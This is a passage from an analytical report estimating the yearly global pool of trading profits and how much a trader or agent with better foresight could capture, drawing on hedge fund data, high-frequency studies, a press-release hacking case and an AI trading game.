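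Even if $5bn is right, it is only part of what high-frequency traders earn. It excludes futures, currencies, government bonds and options, where many prices are linked and races are probably common. It also excludes the margin that fast firms earn when they quote prices themselves, and their profits from predicting price moves over the next few minutes.

Fast firms' net gain is less than the $5bn, because they were partly taking money from one another. The six firms that won most of the races had also posted 42% of the offers that winners took. A superb forecaster with an ordinary connection would win almost none of the $5bn, because somebody else would already have traded by the time a forecast could help.

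Adding the $5bn to the $56bn would probably count some money twice. A race to buy produces a burst of buying and often a higher price within the same minute, and that combination raises Kadan and Manela's estimate. In the London data, races accounted for 31% of all price impact, so the overlap could be large.

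## Combining the counts into one range

Adding LCH's total for hedge funds to Crisil's totals for trading firms and banks gives $918bn for 2025. After corrections, the combined total is about $500bn for 2025 but only about $200bn for 2024. A reasonable central estimate of a year's trading profits is therefore $350bn, with a range of $150bn to $700bn.

### Correcting the 2025 total

All figures in the table are in billions of dollars.

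| Step | Hedge funds | Banks | Trading firms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported gains and revenue | 543 | 261 | 114 | 918 |
| Add fees and costs charged to investors | +193 | – | – | 1,111 |
| Subtract the return on cash and shares | −464 | – | – | 647 |
| Subtract financing, contract design and similar income | – | −112 | – | 535 |
| Subtract client service within market making | – | −19 | – | 516 |
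| Subtract gains on private stakes and the return on own capital | – | – | −18 | 498 |
| **Trading profit** | **272** | **130** | **96** | **498** |
| Subtract operating costs, only if owners' profit is wanted | −89 | −65 | −38 | 306 |

The largest correction is for the market return. The earlier middle case guessed an equity exposure of 0.35, and better evidence comes from Aurum's *Hedge Fund Deep Dive* (2026), a data review by a firm that picks hedge funds for clients. It lists the monthly returns of hedge funds and of MSCI World, an index of shares in developed countries. In 2025, when the index did one point better than its monthly average, the funds tended to do about 0.33 points better than theirs. The table uses that exposure, a 4% return on cash and a 21% return on shares. (Aurum gives 19.5% for the index, but that seems to leave out dividends.)

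An exposure 0.1 higher would reduce the total by another $82bn. Aurum's figures for the five years to 2025 imply an exposure of only about 0.22, which would add $90bn.

The fees are uncertain too. In *Market Statistics*, Alkan, Askanazi and colleagues (2025), economists at America's securities regulator, used confidential filings to the agency. They estimate that hedge funds' fees and expenses came to $46.8bn in 2023. LCH's estimate that managers took 50.4% of gains over the past two decades would imply about $222bn for the same year. The filings don't cover every fund, and Alkan and colleagues call their method conservative, but neither is likely to explain a gap that large.

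In 2013, the best year for returns in those filings, the gap between returns before and after fees was 3.0 percentage points. Applying that gap to the $4.51tn that hedge funds managed at the start of 2025 gives $135bn, which is $58bn less than the amount added in the table.

Coalition Greenwich's *Understanding nonbank liquidity provider market-making revenue* (2025) puts banks' market-making revenue at just under $132bn in 2024, about 57% of their trading revenue that year. The same share of their 2025 trading revenue is $149bn, and the table removes the other $112bn as other business. That may be slightly too much, because Bloomberg's *Market Maker Revenue Surges 22% as ‘New Class’ Takes More Ground* (2025) says the $132bn covers only the areas where non-bank firms compete. Banks also make markets in complicated products that those firms avoid.

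Much of the $112bn is probably income from lending. Oliver Wyman's *Will The New Liquidity Providers Leave Banks Behind?* describes how banks' dealers have moved over the past decade from taking risks to financing others who take them. The further $19bn is a guess at what clients pay for services such as being able to trade with a bank on credit.

Gains on private stakes are hard to measure because few trading firms disclose them. Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Trading Haul Juiced by Surging Bet on Anthropic* (2025) reports that private companies and funds added about $830m to Jane Street's revenue in the third quarter of 2025, or 12% of the total. Applying 12% to all non-bank proprietary trading and investment would give $10bn. The table subtracts $18bn instead because Jane Street's fourth quarter probably included larger gains, and because the firms' capital would have earned something without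 any trading.

Jane Street's pay bill gives a rough idea of operating costs. The firm paid its staff $9.38bn in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Jane Street’s Pay Pool More Than Doubled to $9.4 Billion in 2025* (2026). That was 24% of its revenue, and it excludes spending on computers and data. The table uses assumed total costs of 40% of trading profit for trading firms, 50% for banks, and $750,000 per employee for hedge funds, which employ roughly 119,000 people by Aurum's estimate. On these assumptions, operating costs take up about $190bn of the $498bn.

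### Gains that appear in two accounts

Jane Street's gain on its stake in the hedge fund Situational Awareness may be counted in both the hedge fund and the trading firm totals. Hedgeweek reports that the fund returned roughly 200% in 2025. If Jane Street had $500m in it at the start of that year, the $918bn could include the same $1bn gain twice.

The fund's losses in July 2026 left the stake flat for the year, but Doherty and colleagues report that it was still up since the investment was made. The remaining gain must therefore have come before 2026, so some of it could be in the 2025 totals.

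The double-counted amount was probably small. Anthropic accounted for the vast majority of the $830m in the third quarter, so hedge fund stakes can't have added much then. The table needs no separate correction because the $18bn already covers investments in funds. Subtracting a stake again as a double count would also remove it from the hedge fund's account, but the fund's own trading profit belongs in the pool.

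Interest can also be counted twice. Trading firms borrow from banks, as Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *Market-making and wider product reach power NBLP growth* points out. If a firm makes $100m with borrowed money and pays a bank $5m in interest, it may still report $100m of revenue, while the bank also reports the $5m as revenue. Removing the banks' financing income from the total prevents this double count.

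The spread between buying and selling prices doesn't cause the same problem for hedge funds. Suppose small investors push some prices too high, and a hedge fund makes $10m by selling to them but pays market makers $1m in spreads. The fund reports a gain of $9m before fees, and the market makers report $1m. Together these add up to the $10m that the small investors lost.

### Why 2025 isn't a normal year

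Repeating the calculation for 2024 gives a much smaller pool.

| Trading profit | 2024 | 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds | $16bn | $272bn | $144bn |
| Banks | $115bn | $130bn | $122bn |
| Trading firms | $67bn | $96bn | $82bn |
| Total | $198bn | $498bn | $348bn |

Hedge funds made about $428bn before fees in 2024, but a passive investor with the same exposure would have made $412bn. The earlier shortfall of $95bn for that year came mostly from comparing the funds with American shares. Comparing them with a world index removes the shortfall but leaves almost no excess return.

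The central calculation rises by $300bn in one year, and hedge funds account for $256bn of that. As a group, they are unlikely to have gone from almost no skill to a great deal in that time. Luck probably explains part of the change, and the rest may be market returns that the rough estimate misses. A single share index doesn't predict a good year for a fund that owns bonds, gold or Asian shares.

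The average of the two years is more believable because it agrees with longer records. The 22-year sample from Ben-David and colleagues implied about $160bn a year at the industry's current size. Aurum's breakdown of hedge funds' dollar returns after fees over the past ten years provides another check. It attributes 41% to the return on cash, 35% to the share market and 25% to alpha (the percentages are rounded). Applying that 25% to LCH's average gain for 2022–2025 gives about $53bn. Fees and expenses average 2.0% of assets a year in the regulator's filings, which would be $97bn on 2025's capital and bring the total to about $150bn.

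The alpha in Aurum's data also comes from a fairly narrow part of the industry. Alpha made up 60% of the dollar returns of multi-strategy funds but only 3% of those of long-biased funds, which mostly own shares and profit when prices rise. LCH's total includes many long-biased managers.

Banks and trading firms changed less, but some of their growth may not last either. Raman Kalra, who runs Crisil's research on non-bank firms, told The TRADE in *NBLPs knock on the door, banks still own the house* that a growing share of those firms' 2025 growth came from their own risk-taking and investments.

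### What the sum leaves out

Nearly everything missing from these accounts would make the pool larger.

The commodity trading houses are the easiest to add, at $23bn to $46bn minus any part the banks and hedge funds have already reported. Adding them would roughly offset the reduction from using the regulator's lower fees, so the central estimate makes neither adjustment.

Some pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, which invest money for governments, have their own trading desks. A desk that beats the market by 0.2% on $1tn adds $2bn to the pool. Desks that trail the market don't reduce the pool, since they are among the losers, but they make it hard to learn anything from the funds' overall results.

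Crypto markets have their own exchanges and market makers, and many of the winners there don't publish their profits. Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2026) lists the expansion of digital assets among the reasons for non-bank firms' growth, so the $114bn includes at least part of those firms' crypto profits, and only the remaining crypto profits are missing from the sum.

The counts also leave out private individuals who made money. In India's derivatives market, their profits were about 16% of individuals' net losses. If that ratio held everywhere, including these profits would add $18bn to $55bn to the pool.

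Illegal insider trading also adds to the pool, but nobody can say by how much. The sum already includes hedge funds' profits from it, but does not include those of someone like an employee's cousin who buys shares before a takeover, because they appear in no industry's accounts.

Each industry's total also subtracts the losses of its losing firms. The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book* (2026) reports that Situational Awareness sold most of its $16bn of listed shares to Citadel at a 10% discount. Citadel therefore gained up to $1.6bn at the other fund's expense, but the trade would add nothing to an industry total for 2026 because the gain and the loss cancel out.

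In Aurum's data for 2025, the funds that made money appear to have gained $364.1bn after fees, and the others lost $18.0bn. Scaled up to LCH's total, the losses are about $28bn. Many of the funds that made money earned less than a passive investor would have, so the true offset is larger. Adding all of it back would match the definition of the pool, but much of the amount added would be due to luck.

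### The three estimates

| Estimate | Yearly pool | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $150bn | Hedge funds as a group earn only the market return |
| Central | $350bn | Hedge funds' excess return is the average of 2024 and 2025 |
| High | $700bn | 2025 was a normal year, and hedge funds had little exposure to shares |

The low estimate counts only banks and trading firms. It uses the lowest earlier guesses for the share of their revenue that is trading profit, which give $129bn for 2024 and $164bn for 2025. Some hedge funds must win even if the industry as a whole doesn't, so the low estimate is right only if their winnings are small or mostly luck.

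The high estimate uses an equity exposure of 0.20, which gives hedge funds $379bn in 2025. The highest guesses for banks and trading firms add $262bn, and the commodity houses add $46bn, for a total of $687bn.

The losers' accounts gave a range of $159bn to $590bn. This fits the low and central estimates fairly well, although both sides rely partly on the same guesses about banks. The high estimate fits only if the losers' total also includes the roughly $55bn lost by the worst hedge funds and up to $55bn lost to winning individuals. Those additions bring the total to $700bn, but only if every uncertain number is near the top of its range.

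Order data suggest a smaller pool. Kadan and Manela's percentage gave about $56bn a year for informed trading in the world's shares, less than a sixth of the central estimate. Part of the difference is payment for liquidity, which the $56bn is meant to exclude. But hedge funds' $144bn and the earlier guess of $63bn to $121bn for forecasting by banks and trading firms still add up to more than $200bn.

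If informed traders made as much in all other markets combined as they do in shares, the order data would account for $112bn. Slow profits from other people's mistakes, which those data mostly miss, would have to supply another $95bn or more. That is possible but unproven, so the central estimate for the part of the pool that comes from forecasting is more likely too high than too low.

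## Testing the limit with perfect foresight and with new information

The central estimate of $350bn a year measures what today's traders win. A trader who could see further ahead would find profits they all miss, so the estimate isn't necessarily a limit on what that trader could make. Researchers have tested the value of foresight by simulating traders who know the future and by studying people who got news early. That value depends heavily on how far ahead the trader can see.

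### A few seconds ahead

Kearns, Kulesza and Nevmyvaka (2010), in *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability*, calculated the most that a very fast trader who knew the future could have made from American shares in 2008. Their simulated trader follows three rules:

1. Every 10 milliseconds, if the best quotes have changed, it can buy or sell any number of shares at the prices that other traders are offering.
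2. It must reverse each trade after a fixed holding period, which ranges from 10 milliseconds to 10 seconds.
3. It knows all later prices, so it picks the most profitable trade, or doesn't trade if none would make money.

The trader places only aggressive orders, so it always pays the gap between buying and selling prices. If others bid $20.00 for a share and offer it at $20.01, the trader buys at $20.01 and makes money only if the bid is above $20.01 when the holding period ends. A larger order uses up the best offers, and the trader pays worse prices for the rest.

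The simulation used complete order records for 19 of the most heavily traded shares on Nasdaq. The researchers then scaled up the results to 6,279 American shares on all exchanges, based mainly on how often each share's quotes changed.

| Holding period | 19 shares, Nasdaq only | All American shares |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $3.4bn | $21.3bn |
| 1 second | about $120m | – |
| 10 milliseconds | $62,000 | $21m |

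Profits fall sharply at short holding periods because prices seldom move far enough in that time to cover the cost of trading twice. The scaled-up figure for 10 milliseconds is less reliable than the one for 10 seconds, because it is about 340 times the figure for the 19 shares, compared with about 6 times at 10 seconds.

No real trader could have made the $21.3bn. The simulated trader pays no fees, reacts instantly and never moves a price. It can even take the same offer up to 100 times a second, because the simulation puts the offer back after each trade. Fees alone would make a big difference. To earn $3.4bn from the 19 shares, the trader has to buy and resell 195 billion shares, and fees of 1.2 cents a share for the round trip would come to $2.3bn. (A trader who knew the fees in advance would skip the smallest trades and lose less than that.)

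Kearns and colleagues believe that recognising even 10% of the profitable opportunities would be extremely hard. They conclude that all the firms trading this way in American shares made at most $2.1bn in 2008. But the 10% is a judgement about real firms, and a far better forecaster might beat it. For such a forecaster, $21.3bn is the safer upper limit, which is only 0.04% of the roughly $52tn of shares traded that year.

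The $2.1bn seems to have been about what real firms earned. Aquilina and colleagues' estimate of profits from high-frequency races implies about $2.8bn for American exchanges in 2018.

The study is dated in other ways. The financial crisis made 2008 an unusually good year for fast traders, and early results for 2009 were about half as large. The firms have also changed. Hudson River Trading and Jane Street now often hold positions for minutes or longer, and together they took in about $52bn in 2025. The study leaves out market making, futures, exchange-traded funds and anything held for longer than 10 seconds, so this figure doesn't contradict it. Fast firms seem to have made more money by predicting prices further ahead.

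### How often to trade

Even a trader who knows every future price has to decide how often to trade. Halkiewicz (2025), in *The Omniscient yet Lazy Investor*, works out the best frequency for someone who knows everything but finds trading tiresome. This investor always takes the right side, so the gain in each period is the size of the price change, up or down. Over n periods the profit is

R = n × (r − s) − L,

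where r is the average price change in a period, s is the cost of each trade, and L is the total cost of making the decisions, such as effort or computing time.

Trading more often raises the gross gain because prices keep reversing. If a share goes from $100 to $103 and back to $101, someone who trades once makes $1, while someone who trades both the rise and the fall makes $5. But prices change less over shorter periods, and the cost of each trade stays the same.

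Halkiewicz assumes that the average price change over a period of length Δ is κΔ^H. Here κ depends on how volatile the price is, and H on how quickly price changes grow with time. Ignoring L, the best period is

Δ* = [s ÷ κ(1 − H)]^(1/H).

If the price follows an ordinary random walk, H is 0.5. The average price change over the best period is then exactly twice the cost of a trade, so costs take half the gross gain. The table shows this for an invented share whose price moves by $1 in an average day, with a cost of 5 cents per trade.

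| Trades a day | Average price change | Gross gain | Costs | Net gain per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.05 | $0.95 |
| 25 | $0.20 | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| 100 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 400 | $0.05 | $20.00 | $20.00 | $0 |

If the cost doubles to 10 cents, the best frequency falls to 25 trades a day and the net gain halves to $2.50. Price impact raises a large trader's cost per share as the order grows. Someone with a lot of money should therefore trade less often than someone with a little, and has more to gain from predicting prices days or years ahead than seconds ahead.

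### A few hours ahead

From 2010 to 2015, hackers broke into three news services that publish companies' press releases and sold the unpublished releases to traders. Those traders came about as close as real people have to perfect foresight over a few hours. *Price Revelation from Insider Trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2019) reports that companies usually sent their earnings announcements to a news service several hours before publication, which typically came after the stock market had closed. The traders bought or sold that afternoon, before the news came out.

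Sometimes they had much less time. America's securities regulator, the SEC (2015), alleged that in May 2013 they had 36 minutes between when a company sent a profit warning and when it was published. They started betting against the shares after 10 minutes and made $511,000.

The SEC charged 32 defendants and put the scheme's illegal profits at more than $100m. Other figures cover parts of the scheme, so adding them could count some profits twice. The U.S. Secret Service (2019) attributes more than $30m to one criminal network and about $15m to Vitaly Korchevsky, a former hedge fund manager. Fortune (2016) reports that the SEC later accused five more traders and their companies of making over $19.5m.

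Most of these figures come from the authorities themselves, but they have some support. An appeals court upheld Korchevsky's conviction, according to Justia's *United States v. Korchevsky* (2021). By May 2016 the authorities had recovered over $52m from 11 defendants who settled, according to the SEC's *Litigation Release No. 23530* (2016).

$100m over more than five years isn't much for people who had the next day's news. *Price Revelation from Insider Trades* (2026), a later lecture by the same researchers, Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, counts 724 announcements on which the group is known to have traded. If those produced the whole $100m, they averaged $138,000 each.

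That is plausible. Kadan and Manela estimate that knowing the next closing price of an average American share is worth about $48,000 on a day with earnings news. The hackers' customers should have done better than average, because they preferred large companies, shares that were cheap to trade and big surprises.

Akey and colleagues' sample contains about 44,000 earnings announcements over six years, or 7,300 a year. At the same average of $138,000 per announcement, seeing all of them early would be worth roughly $1bn a year. Traders with more money could have made more from each announcement, but the traders in this case were already moving prices against themselves.

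Akey and colleagues compared companies whose news service had been hacked with companies whose service had not. When hackers had access, about 15% of the price reaction to an earnings surprise came before publication. This figure is an average over all announcements the hackers could access, including many that the group may not have traded on. In the cases the SEC documented, the figure was as high as 50%, although prosecutors may have picked the cases with the most obvious price moves.

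Suppose a share will fall by $20 on bad news. If it has already fallen by $10 when a trader sells just before publication, the trader makes only the remaining $10. In Kyle's one-round model, the informed trader also stops when the price has moved halfway.

The group probably didn't cause the whole early move. In the cases where Akey and colleagues could see individual trades, total volume in the shares rose by more than the defendants traded. Professional traders also responded more strongly to small investors' trading on the afternoons when the hackers had access. They seem to have noticed unusual orders and traded in the same direction, without knowing what the press release said. Market makers charged more for trading on those afternoons too.

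### Tomorrow's newspaper

The hackers' customers knew the news, but they still had to work out what it would do to prices. *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?* (2026), from the investment firm Elm Wealth, describes a game based on this problem. In the game, 120 adults with financial training saw front pages of the Wall Street Journal a day early, with any mention of market moves blacked out. They could bet on or against the S&P 500 and 30-year American government bonds, using borrowed money if they liked. Each player got 15 days, one from each year from 2008 to 2022.

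On average they broke even, and about a sixth lost everything. Five very experienced professional traders did much better. In June 2026 Elm published results for AI models that had played the same 15 days ten times.

| Player | Correct direction | Average result from $1m |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.9% | $3.34m |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 62.6% | $2.76m |
| Five professional traders | – | $2.3m |
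| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | $0.53m |

Gemini was right more often than wrong but still lost almost half its money, because its average bet was about 15 times its capital on shares and 18 times on bonds. With a bet of 15 times capital, a 7% move against it wipes out everything. Elm estimates long-run growth as the average return minus half the variance. For Gemini that is 8.3% minus 14.2%, or a loss of about 6% a day.

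When Elm told the models to draw on its founders' book about bet sizes, they bet far less. Gemini then made a profit, while Claude ended with $1.37m instead of $3.34m. Elm sells both investment management and the book, so it has an interest in showing that bet sizes matter, but the arithmetic is sound.

The evidence that the models can predict prices is weaker. Playing the same 15 days ten times gives only 30 separate bets, and someone tossing a coin would get at least 20 of them right about one time in twenty. The models may also remember those days, because their training data probably include accounts of what markets did. Elm gave them no market data and checked the reasoning of every model except Grok for cheating, but a memory could affect a guess without appearing in the reasoning. Newer models may play better, though.

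In Elm's data, someone who knew the prices themselves in advance would have turned $1m into about $6.1m in 15 trades by betting ten times their capital on the right direction for shares alone. No market could absorb bets growing at that rate for long. The game lets players trade any amount at the closing price, so it tests forecasting without price impact.

### The trillion dollars in government bonds

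Foresight over years could be worth much more, because prices can move much further in that time. In a January 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if markets are wrong about when very powerful AI will arrive, there is "easily $1 trillion" to be made from American government bonds alone.

Their argument starts from real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be very rich soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. If AI were about to bring either result, people would save less and borrow more, and real rates would rise. The standard formula is

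r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real rate, ρ is how much people discount the future (including the chance of dying), g is expected growth, and σ is how strongly they prefer steady spending over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, while growth of 30% gives 31%.

At the end of 2022 the American 30-year real rate was only 1.6%. Chow and colleagues put a published forecast of when such AI would arrive into a version of this model, and it gave a 30-year rate of 5.9%. With no chance of such AI, the model gave 2.8%. If the forecast was right and markets came to agree with it, long-term rates should therefore rise by about 3 percentage points. The $1tn follows in three steps:

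1. For each point that interest rates rise, a bond's price falls by a percentage roughly equal to its duration, a measure in years of how long its payments take to arrive. Privately held American government bonds had an average duration of about 4 years, so a 3-point rise would cut their value by 12%.
2. Private investors held about $17tn of these bonds, and 12% of that is $2.04tn.
3. Bonds with more than 10 years to run accounted for 55% of the sensitivity to interest rates. If only long-term rates rise, the loss is about $1.1tn, which Chow and colleagues round down to $1tn.

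A trader can profit from the fall by shorting the bonds, which means borrowing them, selling them, and buying them back later at a lower price.

But the $1tn is a one-off sum, while the trading-profit pool is a yearly flow. If the correction took ten years, it would average $100bn a year, less than a third of the central estimate for the pool.

The $1tn is also what all the bondholders together would lose. No single trader could win all of it, because that would require shorting every long-term bond at the original price. If those bonds have an average duration of 15 years, the calculation implies that there are about $2.5tn of them. A trader who shorted 5%, or $125bn, would make about $56bn, but selling even that many bonds would push prices down before the trader had finished.

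The duration rule also overstates large falls. Chow and colleagues mention a fund with a duration of 20 years, which would lose 60% under the rule. A bond that makes a single payment in 20 years would lose only about 44% if its interest rate rose from 1.6% to 4.6%.

However, the $1tn covers only one kind of asset. Interest rates affect the value of shares, property and almost everything else, so a mistake of this size would mean many other prices are wrong too.

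Chow and colleagues think markets are usually efficient and doubt that professional investors would overlook so much profit, so they don't claim that it is definitely there. They take low interest rates mainly as evidence that powerful AI is further away than some people think.

Low rates could also persist because shorting bonds pays off only if other people change their minds while money is still useful. If powerful AI kills everyone or makes everyone rich before rates rise, a trader who predicted it correctly gets nothing worth having. An investor who expects this may spend more instead of shorting bonds, and one person's spending has no noticeable effect on interest rates.

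### Prices that are wrong by half

The economist Fischer Black thought large pricing errors were normal. In his 1986 essay *Noise*, he proposed calling a market efficient if prices are between half and twice the true value, and he guessed that almost all markets meet this standard at least 90% of the time. His guess would be hard to test because nobody can observe true value.

If Black was even partly right, the total mispricing is very large. Suppose the prices of the world's listed shares, which are worth about $140tn, are wrong by 20% on average. The errors then add up to $28tn, or 80 times the central estimate of the yearly pool. Today's traders can't collect most of this because they don't know which prices are wrong, but a far better forecaster might.

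A trader can know a share's true value without knowing when the price will reach it. The table shows how much more than the market a trader earns each year on a share that trades at $50 and is worth $100, assuming its true value grows in line with the market. In the last column, the trader's own buying pushes the price up to $75, so the average purchase price is $62.50.

| Years until price reaches value | Yearly excess return, buying at $50 | Yearly excess return, buying at $62.50 |
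|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% |
| 5 | 14.9% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 2.4% |

Over ten years, even a share bought at half its value gives a return that some good hedge funds have matched. The trader would still make far more money than those funds, because an excess return of 4.8% on $1tn is $48bn a year. Few funds can earn such returns on anything like that amount.

### Owning the right assets before they rise

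Sometimes the value of an asset changes as well as its price. If one kind of asset suddenly becomes far more important than everything else, the people who already own it gain a much larger share of the world's wealth. Some people expect AI to do this to chips, data centres or the companies that build AI models.

Suppose the world has $100tn of assets, of which chip makers account for $1tn. An investor has $10bn, or 0.01% of all wealth, and puts it all into chip makers. If their value rises a hundredfold and nothing else changes, the investor has $1tn, or 0.5% of the new total of $199tn. That is 50 times the investor's original share.

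This gain can far exceed a normal year's pool because the losers fall behind the market just by owning other things, without having to make any bad trades that year. Sharpe's arithmetic still holds, but the earlier reason for expecting a small pool, that people who keep losing will stop trading, doesn't apply.

But the investor in the example owned 1% of the chip makers before the rise and still owns 1% afterwards. To get half of the world's wealth this way, the investor would have to own nearly all of them beforehand. That would cost at least $1tn at the old prices, and nobody could buy whole industries at those prices.

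The assets that rise most may also be too small for a large investor. Chow and colleagues report that the shares of lithium producers rose by 461% after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, although the use of lithium in the bombs was secret. Someone who knew the secret could have multiplied their money more than fivefold, but they could have invested only a limited amount because the producers were a few small companies.

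### What still limits a trader who can see years ahead

Borrowing is the obvious way to make more from a correct forecast, but it makes the order of events matter as well as the final result. Suppose a trader with $10bn shorts $50bn of bonds with a duration of 15 years. If interest rates first fall by one point, the trader loses about $7.5bn, and the lenders will probably demand more cash or close the position. A one-point fall is quite possible, since the 30-year real rate rose by two points in 2022 alone. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that a trader may have to give up the position before the market corrects.

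The hedge fund Situational Awareness seems to have run into this problem in July 2026, when its lenders demanded cash and it had to sell most of its shares to Citadel. (Chow and colleagues thank the fund's founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others, for comments on their post.) If those shares eventually rise as much as Aschenbrenner expected, Citadel will get most of the gain. A trader who doesn't borrow can wait, but can invest only the money they already have.

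Over long periods, imitators can both hurt and help a successful investor. American rules require large investment managers to publish their holdings in listed American shares every quarter, so other investors can copy a successful manager. Copying raises the price of shares the manager still wants to buy, but it also raises the value of those the manager already owns, and can bring the price to its true value in one year instead of ten. A manager who has finished buying would therefore welcome imitators. The hackers' customers, by contrast, had only a few hours to trade, so imitators competed with them for the same shares.

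Price impact still limits a trader's profits, however far ahead the trader can see. The size of today's pool is a reasonable limit only for short-term trading, where a trader can take no more than other people lose over seconds or days. For American shares, two very different methods value short-term foresight at about $21bn a year. One is the simulation with 10-second trades in 2008, and the other is Kadan and Manela's estimate for knowing the next day's closing prices in 2024. Better forecasts could raise the second figure, but market makers would respond by charging more.

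The $350bn figure measures what traders find today, but the mistakes already built into prices could be many times larger, so it isn't a limit on what could be made over several years. A trader who could recognise those mistakes might make more than today's entire pool in a year when many of them were corrected. It would need to have bought a great deal beforehand, at prices close to the old ones, and without borrowing so much that a temporary loss forced it to sell.

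## Estimating what one agent could take, and how fast

A trader that won half of the central pool of $350bn every year would collect $1.75tn in ten years. No trader has come close to half. Jane Street, the largest trading firm, took perhaps 6% of the pool in 2025. A new agent with $1bn would need about eight years to build enough capital to win half, even if it doubled its money every year.

### How much the largest traders take now

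| Trader | 2025 result | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | $39.6bn of revenue | Non-bank trading firms, $114.5bn | 35% |
| Jane Street | $39.6bn of revenue | Trading firms and banks, $375.2bn | 11% |
| Top 20 hedge fund managers | $115.8bn for investors | All hedge funds, $543.0bn | 21% |
| TCI | $18.9bn for investors | All hedge funds, $543.0bn | 3.5% |

The figure for Jane Street's revenue comes from Sen (2026), the totals for trading firms and banks from Hedgeweek, and the hedge fund figures from Hedge Fund Alpha.

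If gains on private companies supplied about $7.5bn of Jane Street's revenue, the other $32bn was about 6% of the $498bn trading-profit pool for 2025. The $6.7bn that TCI made above the market's return was 1.3% of the pool. The percentages given earlier are not shares of this pool.

The top 20 managers' share partly reflects how much money they managed. They had 16.6% of the industry's assets at the end of 2025, so average returns would have given them about $90bn, which is $26bn less than they made.

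Jane Street's share of non-bank firms' revenue rose from about 26% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Its revenue was $20.5bn in 2024, according to Global Trading's *Jane Street took 10% of US equity market in 2024*. Hedgeweek reports that non-bank firms' revenue rose 45% in 2025, which implies a 2024 total of about $79bn. In 2024 Jane Street handled more than 10% of North American share trading and 8% of the options cleared in the United States.

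### Medallion

The best long record of trading skill belongs to Medallion, a fund run by Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded. Medallion returned almost 40% a year on average from 1988 to 2023, according to *The ‘Quant King’ who shook the world of hedge funds* (Oster and Burton, 2024). That is after fees, which Simons eventually raised to 5% of assets and 44% of profits.

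*A life's rich tapestry*, The Economist's review of Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book about Renaissance, reports that the firm's Medallion fund had earned $100bn in trading profits by then. ICE, which runs exchanges, gives a similar total in its introduction to an interview with Zuckerman, along with an average return of 66% a year before fees. Both probably took their figures from the book, so they count as one source. The total is plausible, because a $10bn fund that earns 66% a year makes $6.6bn a year, or $100bn in about 15 years.

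Simons kept the fund small on purpose. He stopped taking new money from clients in 1993, removed outside investors in 2005, and paid out the profits every year to hold the fund at around $10bn. Oster and Burton write that he believed the fund's algorithms would stop working if it grew too large.

Medallion's percentage return is therefore a poor guide to how many dollars a larger fund could have made. Bradford Cornell, a finance professor, calculated that $100 invested at the start of 1988 would have grown to $399m by the end of 2018, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. At that rate, $20m would have become about $80tn, more than all American listed shares are worth today. Medallion's actual profits at its full size, $6.6bn a year, would be about 2% of the central pool.

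Renaissance's other funds, which are open to the public, have sometimes done far worse than Medallion. In 2020 they had double-digit losses while Medallion gained 76%. This is only weak evidence that their size was the problem, because they also used different strategies.

### What happens as one trader's share grows

The trader's orders move prices further against it. Suppose its forecasts are worth 10 cents on every $100 it trades, and price impact costs it 4 cents, leaving 6. If it doubles its orders and the impact doubles to 8 cents, it keeps 2 cents on twice as much trading, so its total profit falls by a third. Profit is highest when orders are only a quarter larger than they were originally, and even then it rises by just 4%. A trader in this position has little use for more capital, which would explain why Simons paid out the profits. BloombergQuint's *How Renaissance’s Medallion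 Fund Became Finance’s Blackest Box* reports that competitors see close attention to this effect as one likely reason for the fund's success.

Market makers also widen their quotes when more of the orders they receive come from someone who knows better. Let d be what an informed trader's forecast is worth per share, s what the market maker charges everyone per share, and f the informed fraction of orders. The market maker gains s on each share that noise traders deal in and loses d − s on each informed share. It breaks even when

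(1 − f) × s = f × (d − s), and so s = f × d.

If d is 20 cents, the charge is 2 cents when a tenth of the orders are informed and 10 cents when half are. The increase cuts the informed trader's profit from 18 cents a share to 10 and makes noise traders pay five times as much. Akey and colleagues saw market makers respond the same way, on a smaller scale, by charging more on afternoons when hackers' customers had unpublished press releases.

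An agent that only replaces today's winners needn't drive anyone away, because noise traders have no reason to care which professional wins their money. But if the cost of trading rises fivefold, some small investors will stop trading or buy index funds. If more than four-fifths of their trading disappears, they will pay less in total than they do now. Each departure also raises the share of the remaining orders that are informed, so market makers widen their quotes again.

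Individuals' losses in India's derivatives market fell by 26% in a year, but new rules and a higher tax may have caused much of that, so the drop doesn't show how people respond to a stronger opponent. Some losers can't easily leave the market, such as a manufacturer that has to exchange foreign currency or an index fund that has to buy the shares that enter its index.

Rivals can copy a successful trader or give up. Copying is hard, since many competitors tried to reproduce Medallion's results over three decades and failed. A rival that gives up leaves the profits it would have made to the dominant trader, but it also stops making mistakes the dominant trader could profit from.

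Jane Street's growth has not yet made its rivals' total income fall. The other non-bank firms took in about $58bn in 2024 and $75bn in 2025, a rise of 28%. Volatile markets helped all of them, though, and they might have earned more without Jane Street.

### Why a dominant trader might do better

An agent that needs few staff could keep money that today's winners spend on pay. Jane Street spent roughly $2.68m per person on pay in 2025, nearly seven times the figure at Goldman Sachs, according to Quartz (2026). The highest-earning hedge fund managers made an average of more than $1.4bn, according to Institutional Investor, although that includes gains on their own capital.

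These savings wouldn't add to what the agent takes from the pool, because the pool already includes the roughly $190bn that traders spent on operating costs in 2025.

Low costs could still help the agent win a larger share. If other market makers must charge 1 cent a share to cover their salaries and computers, an agent that needs only 0.2 cents can charge 0.9 and take much of their business. If it then cuts its price to 0.5 cents, investors will be better off, but the pool will shrink unless they trade at least twice as much in response.

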